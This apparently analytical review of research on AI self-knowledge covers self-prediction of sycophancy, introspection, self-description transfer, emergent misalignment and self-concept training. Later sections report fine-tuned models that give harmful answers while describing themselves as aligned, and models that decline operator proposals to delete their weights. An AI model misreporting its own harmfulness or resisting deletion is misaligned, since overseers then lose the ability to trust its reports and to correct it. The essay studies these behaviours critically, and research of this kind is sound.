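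Llama-3.3-70B predicted its own sycophancy poorly. It predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions can't identify the subjects where it gives in most. For the subject that the paper uses as its illustration, it also predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant. When it was given the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The average of the other models' measured rates was a better predictor, correlating with Llama's behaviour at 0.37.

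### Asking about AI in general

A correlation of 0.20 could come from knowledge of Llama or from knowledge of AI assistants. The simplest control keeps the information the same and asks about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". Another takes the answers that other models gave about *themselves* and uses their average to predict the model under test. These are the average correlations over all the evaluations:

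| What the model sees | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helps, but asking about the model itself doesn't. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the noise (the 95% interval for the paired difference is -0.10 to +0.03). Any advantage from asking about the model itself is probably very small.

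The 0.35 is less damaging than it looks because it comes from averaging over many models, which cancels some of their individual mistakes. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers about itself and scores them against every model's behaviour. If the answers contain self-knowledge, they should match that model's behaviour better than other models' behaviour. With the exact questions shown, they correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of 0.02.

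The gap between 0.04 and 0.16 in the top row should also be read with caution. Blandfort and Pawar tested it on their tuning data with the six smaller models. Their usual description of the situation addresses the model as "you" throughout, even when the final question is about AI in general. When they changed only the subject of that question, the correlation was 0.11 for the model itself and 0.19 for AI in general. When they also removed "you" from the description, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.06. The generic question's better score therefore depends on the wording, but the models did not do noticeably better in either version when they answered about themselves.

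The answers suggest why the wording matters. With the usual description, 72% of answers about the model were exactly 0, compared with 49% of answers about AI in general. A model tends to answer questions about itself with a policy ("I would not") and questions about assistants with an estimate of how often the behavior happens, which can vary from one condition to the next.

Another control tests whether models make better use of their own track record than an outsider would. When Blandfort and Pawar gave each model its measured rates on some conditions and asked it to predict the rest, the average correlation was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. Sonnet 4 might be better at reading such records, so they also had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The correlation was 0.24 for a model's own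 record and 0.25 for the others. The useful information came from the record, and models did no better when the record was their own.

These controls all concern AI systems, so they show that a model mostly says about itself what it would say about AI assistants, but not whether it would say the same about Maria or a sea captain. Giving the same answer for every assistant is a mistake only where assistants differ. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in exam knowledge is specific to one model, and a generic answer is nearly right. For breaking the airline's rules, that share is about 97%, and a generic answer is close to useless.

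### The flattering shift

Asking a model about "you" rather than about AI agents in general consistently changes the level of its predictions, which correlation ignores. On the six of nine evaluations that measure plainly harmful behaviour, models that saw only a description predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact questions, the difference was 0.09. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is to their credit, they rated themselves 0.07 higher, so they don't simply give lower numbers for themselves on every evaluation.

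The 0.15 is a gap between two predictions, so it doesn't measure how accurately a model describes itself. On misusing tools under pressure, both predictions were too low, by 0.42 for the model itself and 0.35 for AI in general. On choosing wrong answers for points, the models' predictions for themselves were 0.02 too low on average, while their predictions for AI in general were 0.31 too high. Most of the flattering gap there came from too negative a view of AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it describes those results but doesn't confirm a prediction made beforehand.

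A model's answer that "I would not do that" is weak reassurance, because the same model may predict that other assistants would do it. The gap between its predictions for itself and for other assistants is also direct evidence of the asymmetry that can inflate a leakage ratio, at least when the other individual is another AI.

### Evidence against a complete null

Some signs of self-knowledge remain. Blandfort and Pawar calculated how well each model's predictions tracked its behaviour after accounting for the average behaviour of the other models. When the models were shown the exact questions, this partial correlation was 0.12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.20, and it was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation. The evaluations of demographic bias and sycophancy account for most of the effect. The models' predictions therefore contained information that the other models'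 average behaviour did not. This needn't be self-knowledge, because a model could also find patterns that the average misses by reading the questions carefully.

The airline evaluations are the most interesting test because behaviour differs most between models there. When the opening of each task was shown, predictions about the model itself did better than predictions about AI in general, with correlations of 0.11 versus -0.09 for breaking the rules and 0.22 versus 0.02 for handing customers over. But each of these correlations is based on only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21). For misusing tools under pressure, predictions about AI in general did better than predictions about the model itself (0.43 versus 0.06). None of these differences is strong evidence.

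The results for frontier models are also less certain than the averages suggest. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval of -0.12 to +0.17. This interval is compatible with no improvement, but also with one several times larger than the average self-report score of 0.04. Before the final test, Blandfort and Pawar had committed to claiming "no better" only if the upper end of the interval was below 0.05. It was 0.17, so they report a null result without claiming that the two groups are equal.

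A different kind of test provides some positive evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of an answer helps a second system predict what else the model will do. As a control, it replaces the explanation with one from an unrelated model that gave the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every model family. Part of this advantage may come from the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. However, explaining one answer is a narrower task than describing a general tendency, and models may be better at it.

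### Predicting a single reply

The best-known positive result also concerns single replies. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of its own reply, such as whether the second character would be an "i", whether the next number in the sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the prompt separately to see what the model actually did.

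Before this training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, then tested them on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement could come just from learning facts in the examples, so the main experiment compares two models trained on the same number and mix of examples of Llama-3.1-70B's behaviour. Llama was trained to predict itself, and GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, was trained to predict Llama. Llama's predictions were more accurate by 17 percentage points. In a further experiment, the researchers changed a model's behaviour by training it on another model's replies, without telling it about the change. Its predictions about itself shifted towards its new behaviour.

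Binder and colleagues suggest a fairly ordinary explanation for their own result, which they call self-simulation. A model could predict whether its next number would be even by internally working out the number and then checking whether it is even, without any stored description of itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same point about their result. Whether this counts as "introspection" depends on the definition. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), for instance, requires a model to judge its own state better than a different model could from the same prompt and output.

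Similarity, rather than privileged access, could explain why a model predicts itself well. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues argued that models predict other models better the more alike the two are. A model is most like itself, and they found no further advantage in self-prediction after accounting for similarity. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems fair.

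Another difference is that Binder and colleagues asked a model what it would write in reply to one prompt that it could see, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often it would do something across many situations. A model can compute its reply to a visible prompt as it reads, but no single prompt makes it compute how often it gives in to users who disagree with it about chemistry.

Blandfort and Pawar checked whether training a model to predict its single replies also improves its self-reports about general tendencies. They repeated the single-reply training on four models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, where always guessing the most common answer would score 43.2%. But its self-reports about general tendencies barely improved, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also got much better at predicting single replies, but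 the correlations for their self-reports changed by at most 0.07. They hypothesize that information about the next reply is already present in the network while it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect it to the answer. Under this hypothesis, a rate across many situations isn't present in any single pass, so training can only teach it as a fact to memorize.

Binder and colleagues found a similar limit. Their models failed to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not make them better at related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

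The experiments also differ in their controls, which matters for conflation. Binder and colleagues varied which model answered the questions about Llama, but they didn't ask Llama to predict anyone else. A model that answers questions about itself by working out its own reply could do the same when asked about another model, and it would then be right about itself but wrong about the other model.

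Blandfort and Pawar found some evidence of this. They showed the six smaller models the exact test questions and asked each to predict how a *named* model would do. On exam knowledge, the predictions correlated with the named model's behaviour at 0.41 when a model was predicting itself and at 0.21 when it was predicting another. This difference looks like self-knowledge, but a model's predictions about others also fitted its own behaviour (0.28) better than theirs (0.21). Its own attempt at the question seems to have influenced its prediction whichever model was named. This is close to persona conflation, although the result comes from tuning data, and the self-advantage found there on the same evaluation almost vanished in the final test.

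### Why training on a record changes the record

If models don't know their own tendencies, a developer could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar measured a tendency in four models and then fine-tuned each model to state its own. The tendency was a form of yes-saying, measured by how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. They chose it because models differ in it a good deal, so a generic answer would not describe each model accurately.

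The same weights produce a model's descriptions and its behaviour, so fine-tuning the model to state its record may also change how often it says yes. Because the record describes the model as it was before training, the model could learn it perfectly and still be wrong about itself afterwards.

This happened to some extent with Qwen2.5-72B. After training, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the old record and at 0.85 with its new behaviour, so it described its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. Gemma-4-31B's behaviour hardly changed, and its predictions fitted the old record and the new behaviour about equally well (0.94 and 0.95). Llama-3.3-70B fits the pattern less neatly, because its behaviour changed the most of the four, yet its predictions matched the new behaviour (0.93) better than the record it had learned from (0.74). The safe procedure is to measure the behaviour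 again after training and score the predictions against the new measurements. In principle, one could then train on the new record and repeat until training no longer changes the behaviour.

Training can also make a model easier to predict without teaching it anything about itself. Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.41 after this training, but the average behaviour of *other* models became a better predictor of Gemma by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them. Subtracting this leaves a gain of about 0.29 that seems specific to Gemma. All four models made some model-specific gain on demographic bias, which is further evidence against a complete null. They made no consistent gain of this kind on exam knowledge or sycophancy.

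### Giving the description to another model

A model's description of itself could contain knowledge that the model fails to use when asked for a percentage. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, looked for such knowledge without asking for any predictions. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code. They asked whether a model's description of itself can similarly reproduce that model's preferences when another model reads it.

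Ten models from nine labs each chose between two short options in 110 questions. In one question, the options are a rounded figure that makes a memorable headline and the exact figure with its decimals. Other questions concern moral priorities, culture, AI governance and the model itself. Each model answered every question several times, with the options in both orders, so its profile is a list of probabilities. For example, a model that picked the rounded figure in three of four tries has a probability of 0.75 for that question.

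The fidelity score compares two such profiles. For a question where one model picks the first option with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, Babu and colleagues calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

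$H$ is the uncertainty of a choice in bits, which is 0 when the model always picks the same option and 1 when it picks each half the time. Fidelity is 1 minus the average divergence over all $n$ questions:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{JSD}(p_i,q_i).$$

Fidelity is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for two models that always make opposite choices. Moderate disagreements lower it only a little. If one model picks an option with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, the divergence is about 0.19, so that question still contributes 0.81. A fidelity of 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that two models agree on 89% of the questions. Two unrelated models scored about 0.89 on average before either had read anything, and a model tested twice scored 0.979 against itself, so the useful part of the scale is narrow.

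To test a description, the experimenters put it in the hidden instructions of a second model, the receiver, which then answers the 110 questions. The gain is the receiver's fidelity to the author with the description minus its fidelity without it.

In their worked example, the author is deepseek-v3 and the receiver is glm-4.5-air. Without a description, the receiver's fidelity to the author was 0.886. With deepseek-v3's 500-word account of itself, fidelity fell to 0.831 (a gain of -0.055), so the description made glm-4.5-air less like deepseek-v3.

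A fresh copy of deepseek-v3 that read the same description scored 0.929, and another that read nothing scored 0.985. The description therefore lowered the score by 0.056, almost exactly as much as it did for glm-4.5-air. The copy that read the description scored 0.098 higher than the receiver only because deepseek-v3 was closer to the author to begin with, so the gap is not evidence that it recognized itself in the description and made better use of it.

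The other pairs gave similar results. Across 20 combinations of author and receiver, 500-word descriptions produced an average gain of -0.018. Ten combinations had losses that were statistically significant on their own, and one had a significant gain. Results did not improve when descriptions were roughly 100 or 2,000 words long, when authors were told what the text was for, or when receivers were told to answer exactly as the entity described would. For every kind of self-description in the hidden instructions, the data rule out an average gain of 0.01 or more.

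### When a text does carry preferences over

Babu and colleagues showed that text in a prompt can change a model's preferences substantially, which rules out one explanation for this null result. They gave receivers an answer key listing the author's usual choice on each of the 110 questions. Those receivers reached a fidelity of 0.955 to 0.960 across three groups of models, nearly as high as a model's fidelity to itself.

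A model can copy answers from a list without understanding a description, so they also tested preferences that they had assigned to the models. They wrote three policies of about 150 words each. One describes a cautious assistant that defers to human oversight, another an exploratory assistant that values its own autonomy, and the third an impartial assistant that cares only about total welfare. Under each policy, three models answered the questions and wrote descriptions of themselves. When placed in another model's prompt, these descriptions produced an average gain of 0.185, nearly as much as the policy texts themselves (0.198). The same receivers gained nothing from ordinary self-descriptions on the same questions (-0.010).

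Models can therefore use a description of someone's preferences, and they can write a usable one when told what the preferences are. The two cases differ too much to conclude from this that ordinary models don't know their own preferences. An author under a policy had the policy in its prompt and could more or less restate it. The assigned preferences were also much further from the receivers' usual choices. Receivers' average fidelity before reading anything was about 0.68 for assigned preferences, compared with 0.86 for ordinary profiles, so there was more room to improve.

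Another control weakens that conclusion further. Babu and colleagues gave receivers 50 to 57 of the author's real choices on one half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The average gain was -0.008, with an interval of -0.041 to +0.024, so even examples that were true and specific to the author didn't help. Either an ordinary model's preferences have too little structure for anyone to infer one choice from another, or receivers are bad at finding that structure. In both cases, even an author with perfect self-knowledge might fail to write a useful 500-word description. The prediction test is therefore better evidence about self-knowledge, while the transfer test mainly shows that a model's account of itself shouldn't replace measuring its choices.

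They also tested whether a model describes itself better than an observer does when both have the same evidence. The model and the observer, a second model, each wrote a description of the first model from the same list of its past choices. When the first model then used each description, its fidelity to its usual choices was 0.781 with its own and 0.771 with the observer's. A repeat with more stable questions gave 0.852 and 0.846. Neither difference is more than noise. But the experimenters didn't tell the first model that the list was its own, so the test gave it no particular reason to add information about itself from beyond the list.

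### Whether the descriptions are interchangeable

The closest this work comes to testing for conflation is a comparison of descriptions by different authors. If a description contains specific information about its author, a receiver that reads it should end up closer to that author than a receiver that reads a third model's description. The average advantage was barely detectable, at 0.006. Babu and colleagues also found that the receiver had moved further towards the true author than towards the third model in the group in 46 of 96 comparisons, when chance would give 48.

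This would be expected if every model wrote much the same description of a helpful assistant. It could also happen if the descriptions differ but each receiver reacts to any first-person text in its own habitual way. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The changes that different models' descriptions caused in the same receiver correlated at 0.53 with each other, and at 0.29 with the changes caused by unrelated prose. Reading its own description also moved a model away from its usual choices (from 0.979 to 0.918) about as much as reading another model's did (to 0.926). A 529-word text about ocean currents moved it less, to 0.954.

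None of this involves asking a model to describe a person or a fictional character, so it can't show whether a model would give them its own preferences. To test that, experimenters could have an author write one description of itself and another of, say, a rival assistant or a user whose choices they had already measured. They would then give each description to receivers and score the results against both profiles. If the description of the user brought receivers closer to the author than to the user, the author would have put its own preferences into it.

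## After training a trait: does the self-description follow?

When researchers train an attitude to risk into a model, its self-description changes to match. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained some models to choose gambles and others to choose safe payments, then asked the models about themselves. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* quotes an exchange in which a model is asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries and answers "Risk-seeking". Models trained to choose the safe payments could also report that tendency.

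*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible explanations for this result. The model can't have copied its answer, because no training example described it as risk-seeking and the prompt contained none of its choices, so it may have some access to its own tendency. Alternatively, training may have taught it to take gambles and to call itself a gambler at the same time, without its self-description drawing on its tendency to gamble. The question about lotteries can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also an easy test, since a model that guesses between "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" is right half the time.

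### Preferences too specific to guess

Plunkett and colleagues wanted self-reports that a model could hardly get right by luck. They invented 100 characters' preferences, each for one kind of purchase. Macbeth always chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight $\omega_i$ between -100 and 100. The character picked the option with the higher total

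$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is -80, a high ceiling counts heavily against a condo.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without including the weights each character gave to the attributes. Fine-tuning might not have instilled exactly the intended preferences, so they used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model actually applied. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which could rely only on common sense about condos, the correlations were 0.10 and -0.01.

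Further training on correct reports for half of the characters improved the models' reports for the other half, raising the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also got better at reporting preferences that nobody had trained into them. For 100 new characters with new kinds of purchase, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. The best figure that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

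This is evidence against the simplest version of conflation. A fine-tune that merely made one type of character more probable could not have produced 100 unrelated sets of numbers. But it isn't clear whose preferences the model was reporting. The prompts began "Imagine you are Macbeth", so every self-report came from a character the model was playing. And because the model only chose condos when playing Macbeth, it may have learned either what Macbeth wants or what to want in a condo. Asking it what Thor would look for in a condo could distinguish these possibilities. Plunkett and colleagues are agnostic about whether any of this is introspection.

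### One added vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what the fine-tuning does inside the network. (Out-of-context reasoning means using something learned in training to answer a prompt that doesn't contain it.) They used a common method called LoRA, which leaves the network's own weights alone and trains a small adapter beside them. For a layer with weights $W$ and input $x$, the output becomes

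$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the trained matrices, $r$ is the adapter's rank and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A higher rank lets the adapter add more varied vectors to the activations. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $Ax$ is just a number, so the adapter adds the same vector every time and only the amount varies.

The adapter that Wang and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma 3 12B had rank 64, so it could have done something complicated. They recorded what it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and almost all of these additions lay along a single line. They then replaced the adapter with a single trained steering vector, added only at the last token before the answer. This worked about as well as the adapter, and the model both took the trained option and described itself correctly.

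They could partly interpret the vector. For the model trained on safe choices, the vocabulary items closest to it included "cautious", "cautions", words for lowering or reducing in several languages, and "clarinet". They hypothesize that the model already had a representation of caution that it used for many purposes, and that fine-tuning pushed the activations towards it. This single change would then explain the shift in both the choices and the self-description.

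In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) then looked for the smallest change that produces a correct self-report. They trained models to make risky choices, write insecure code, or play a game in which the model must get the user to say a target word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. The scores below are the proportion of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly.

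| Task | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Larger adapter, all layers | Directly trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Word game, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The first column gives the best single layer for each task, which slightly overstates the results. Even so, a very small change is enough for the risk and code tasks.

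Bozoukov and colleagues also checked whether the vectors for risk and code share a general component of self-knowledge, and found no sign that they do. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from -0.27 to 0.19. When the researchers applied the risk vectors and asked about code, only 18 to 22% of answers counted as self-aware. When they applied the code vectors and asked about risk, 10 or 11% did. They suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for each context rather than develop one unified awareness.

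Wang and colleagues found that a vector trained only to produce risky choices also changes the model's self-report. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the report comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But that is hard to accept given one of his own criteria for introspection, which is that a report must not be a direct translation of an internal state into words. His example of a report that fails is a model that begins a sentence with "I am thinking about" and ends it with "love" because someone has stimulated the neurons for that word. The model needn't have recognised anything about itself. A vector that makes risk-related words more likely could produce "risk-seeking" in the same way, especially when the question is "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", as in one of Bozoukov and colleagues' prompts.

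The adapter added its vector while the model was processing the passage about Trafalgar, so nothing in the mechanism seems to tie the vector to the assistant. Such a vector could just as easily change an answer about Maria.

Wang and colleagues reported one failure that fits this picture. They trained a model to gamble when the prompt contained a certain trigger and to play safe otherwise. The model learned this almost perfectly, but it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had such a trigger. The model already has the one concept it needs for "I am risky", but "I am risky when I see this phrase" requires more, and there may be no existing direction for it. Betley and colleagues got better results on this task, though, so the failure may be specific to the model or the training.

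### Harmful models that know it, up to a point

Emergent misalignment is a harder test, because the trait is unflattering and the training examples cover only a small part of the behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the misalignment by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to assess themselves, with both scores running from 0 to 1.

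| Stage | Harmful behaviour | Self-assessed harm |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models averaged 0.07 for harmful behaviour. Across all 15 models (three original, six harmful and six realigned), the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-assessment tracks a model's actual state.

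The second row of the table doesn't fit that conclusion well. Correct trivia answers brought the self-description most of the way back to normal, but much of the harmful behaviour remained. The gap comes mainly from the two smaller models, since the full-sized model's harm score fell to 0.18. The scoring method probably doesn't explain the gap. The harm score uses the worst of ten replies, whereas a model asked about itself may describe its typical reply, but the researchers scored the models the same way before realignment, when the harm and self-description scores were close. A developer who relied on the smaller models' descriptions of themselves would have thought realignment had worked.

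### Six fine-tunes and two kinds of self-report

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether the subject of the harmful training affects how well a model's self-description matches its behavior. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, extreme sports advice, legal advice and security advice. Each copy answered 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and a 4 or 5 counted as harmful.

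They then showed each model descriptions of two AI systems and asked which it more closely resembled. One system was clearly aligned and gave balanced answers and challenged harmful stereotypes. The other was clearly misaligned and, for example, considered gender equality unnecessary. They used 150 such pairs, ran each ten times, and varied the order of the descriptions.

The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of runs. That description was accurate, since they gave a harmful answer to 87 to 93% of the questions at least once in ten runs. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice never chose it, although their rates of harmful answers by the same measure were 65%, 97% and 92%. The security model, among the most harmful of the six, identified with the aligned system every time. Weckauff and colleagues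 call the first group *coherent personas* and the second *inverted personas*.

"Inverted" is slightly too strong. The models also rated themselves from aligned (0) to misaligned (1) in four ways: by choosing a label, by giving a number, by marking an agreement scale, and by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the labels. The three inverted models scored 0.28 to 0.41, well above the original Qwen's 0.04, so their self-descriptions had moved towards misaligned but stayed below the midpoint. A two-option question can hide a partial shift like this, while an experimenter who looked only at the rise in the ratings might have reported another case of behavioural self-awareness. The code models in the GPT-4.1 experiment scored 0.36, in the same range.

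The split also appeared in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply. The table includes a second test, in which the model picks which of two answers it would be more likely to give.

| Llama 3.1 70B trained on | Chose the misaligned description | Picked its own harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% |
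| Insecure code | 1% | 25% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% |

With Qwen, the financial, sports and medical models picked their own harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, respectively, and their own harmless ones at about chance or less. The insecure-code model picked 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones.

Weckauff and colleagues call this task output recognition, but it probably measures what sort of answer each model associates with itself. The alternative answer, written by the original Qwen, was always harmless when the model's own answer was harmful, and harmful when it was harmless. A model that always picked the more harmful text would therefore "recognise" all its harmful answers and none of its harmless ones. The results don't show that any model can tell its own writing from somebody else's. Testing that would require an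 alternative as harmful as the model's own answer.

### Rating answers and regression to the mean

The six models also had to predict the score a judge would give their answers, first without seeing the answer and then with it. All six guessed too high for answers the judge rated harmless and too low for answers it rated harmful. Seeing the answer improved their predictions only modestly.

The models then rated each other's answers, with the same results. The financial-advice model was the most extreme, with a median error of about +2 on answers that deserved a 1. One possible explanation is that a malicious character sees harmful advice as normal and careful answers as odd, so it rates harmful advice too leniently and careful answers too harshly.

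Regression to the mean may explain the errors without a malicious character. A rater who can't judge harm and always answers 3 will be two points too high on every 1 and two points too low on every 5. Partial knowledge softens this pattern but doesn't remove it, because mistakes about a 1 can only go up and mistakes about a 5 can only go down. Coherent and inverted models also didn't differ noticeably when predicting their own scores, which is easier to explain if they were all uncertain. Weckauff and colleagues say they can't distinguish the explanations without more controls. An obvious control would be to have the original Qwen rate the same answers. If its ratings were also pulled towards the middle, a malicious character wouldn't be needed to explain the errors.

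### Separate directions for conduct and self-report

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for harmful behaviour and self-assessment in the models' activations. They computed a direction for harmful behaviour by subtracting the average activations for harmless answers from those for harmful answers. They computed a direction for self-assessment the same way, using answers in which the model rated itself misaligned and answers in which it rated itself aligned. The cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero in every model. Classifiers trained on the activations could detect either property, but a classifier trained on one did not reliably detect the other.

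Weckauff and colleagues see this as support for the idea that a network encodes conduct and self-report separately, so that training can change one without the other, though they call the analysis preliminary. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The directions for conduct and self-report were just as close to perpendicular in the coherent models, whose reports matched their conduct, so the angle can't explain why the two groups differ. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The two directions also come from different tasks. The conduct task involved paragraphs of advice, while the self-report task often involved a single number or label.

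### Answering in character

Suppose a model trained on bad medical advice correctly says that it is misaligned. The persona selection model can explain this without assuming that the trained model has any self-knowledge. If the training has made the assistant a malicious character, that character gives harmful answers on other subjects too, and it would also be in character to answer "yes" when asked whether it is misaligned. The report is true because the same character produces both the report and the conduct. Weckauff and colleagues make this argument about their coherent models. It applies equally well to the risk-taking model, which may describe itself as "Risk-seeking" because that is what a gambler would say.

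If one character produces both a model's conduct and its self-report, the two should change together. This is a prediction, which many claims about personas don't offer. In the security and legal models, conduct and self-report did not change together.

The model trained on bad medical advice chose the misaligned description almost every time. This weakens a possible defense, that many harmful characters think well of themselves and so legal data may produce a character who does harm and denies it. Bad doctors rarely call themselves bad either, so the same explanation should apply to the medical data. Weckauff and colleagues don't know what property of the data separates the two groups. Until someone does, this explanation can fit any result, which was a reader's original complaint about the persona selection model.

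They suggest instead that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful conduct but have little effect on those behind self-description. In a further experiment that supports this, they trained models to claim consciousness *before* the harmful fine-tuning. These models rated themselves as more misaligned, but their rate of harmful answers hardly changed. This explanation fits the results better than the first, but it means giving up the idea that a single coherent character accounts for everything the model does.

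The inverted models' answers don't support introspection either. A model with reliable access to its own behavior should report the harm regardless of what its training was about. These models answered incorrectly every time, on the same question that the coherent models got right. A correct self-report alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has examined its own behavior.

The coherent models' reports may still be more than acting. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares fine-tuning towards a persona with emergent misalignment, using a measure of whether a model internally represents a statement as true. In Llama 3.3 70B, training a persona with the beliefs of another era moved that era's falsehoods only 0.05 towards the region for true statements, and the model defended them 14.2% of the time. Emergent misalignment moved a set of evil historical falsehoods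 by 0.28, and the model defended them 56% of the time. The falsehoods tested were about the world, not the model, but the results suggest that a harmful fine-tune can change more than the role a model plays.

### Training the self-description first

All these experiments change a model's behaviour and then examine its self-description. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) instead changed the self-description and looked for changes in the models' choices. They trained five versions of each of five open models, teaching each version that "I" refers to a different thing: its weights, the process now running, its model family, its goal, or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version covered what counts as the same self and when that self ends. A second AI system checked that none of the dialogues expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

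In one test, an operator proposes to end one of these things while keeping the others, and the model may approve or decline. The version that identified with its weights declined proposals to delete them 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The rise was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. For things that a version did not identify with, 14 of the 20 average rejection rates fell, so the rises don't reflect a general reluctance to change. The versions also act as controls for one another because their training had the same form and length.

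The models' choices followed their definitions of the self quite closely. Weights can exist in two places, so a model that identifies with its weights should lose nothing if an identical copy replaces it. The version with this definition approved such a replacement 74% of the time, compared with 18% for replacement by an unrelated system. The version that identified with its running process, which no copy can continue, approved replacement by an identical copy 11% of the time and by an unrelated system 5% of the time. When models had to choose a training mix for their own successor, each version gave extra emphasis to its own idea of the self in 67 to 88% of responses.

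One of Hao and Ho's results works as a third-person control. They asked whether the models would approve an extra copy of a system when the copy brought no benefit to the task. For the four versions whose self can exist in several places, approval of copying themselves rose from 15% to between 42% and 53%, while approval of copying an unrelated system rose from 0% to between 16% and 29%. The leakage ratios are roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so much of the change wasn't about the self.

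The baseline is limited because the original gpt-oss-120b often refused to answer. It reached a decision in only 9 of 64 responses to the proposal to delete its weights. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. A bigger limitation is that the "behaviour" consists of answers to hypothetical questions. A model that has learned to say "I end when these weights are gone" and then declines to have them deleted may again be saying what suits the character.

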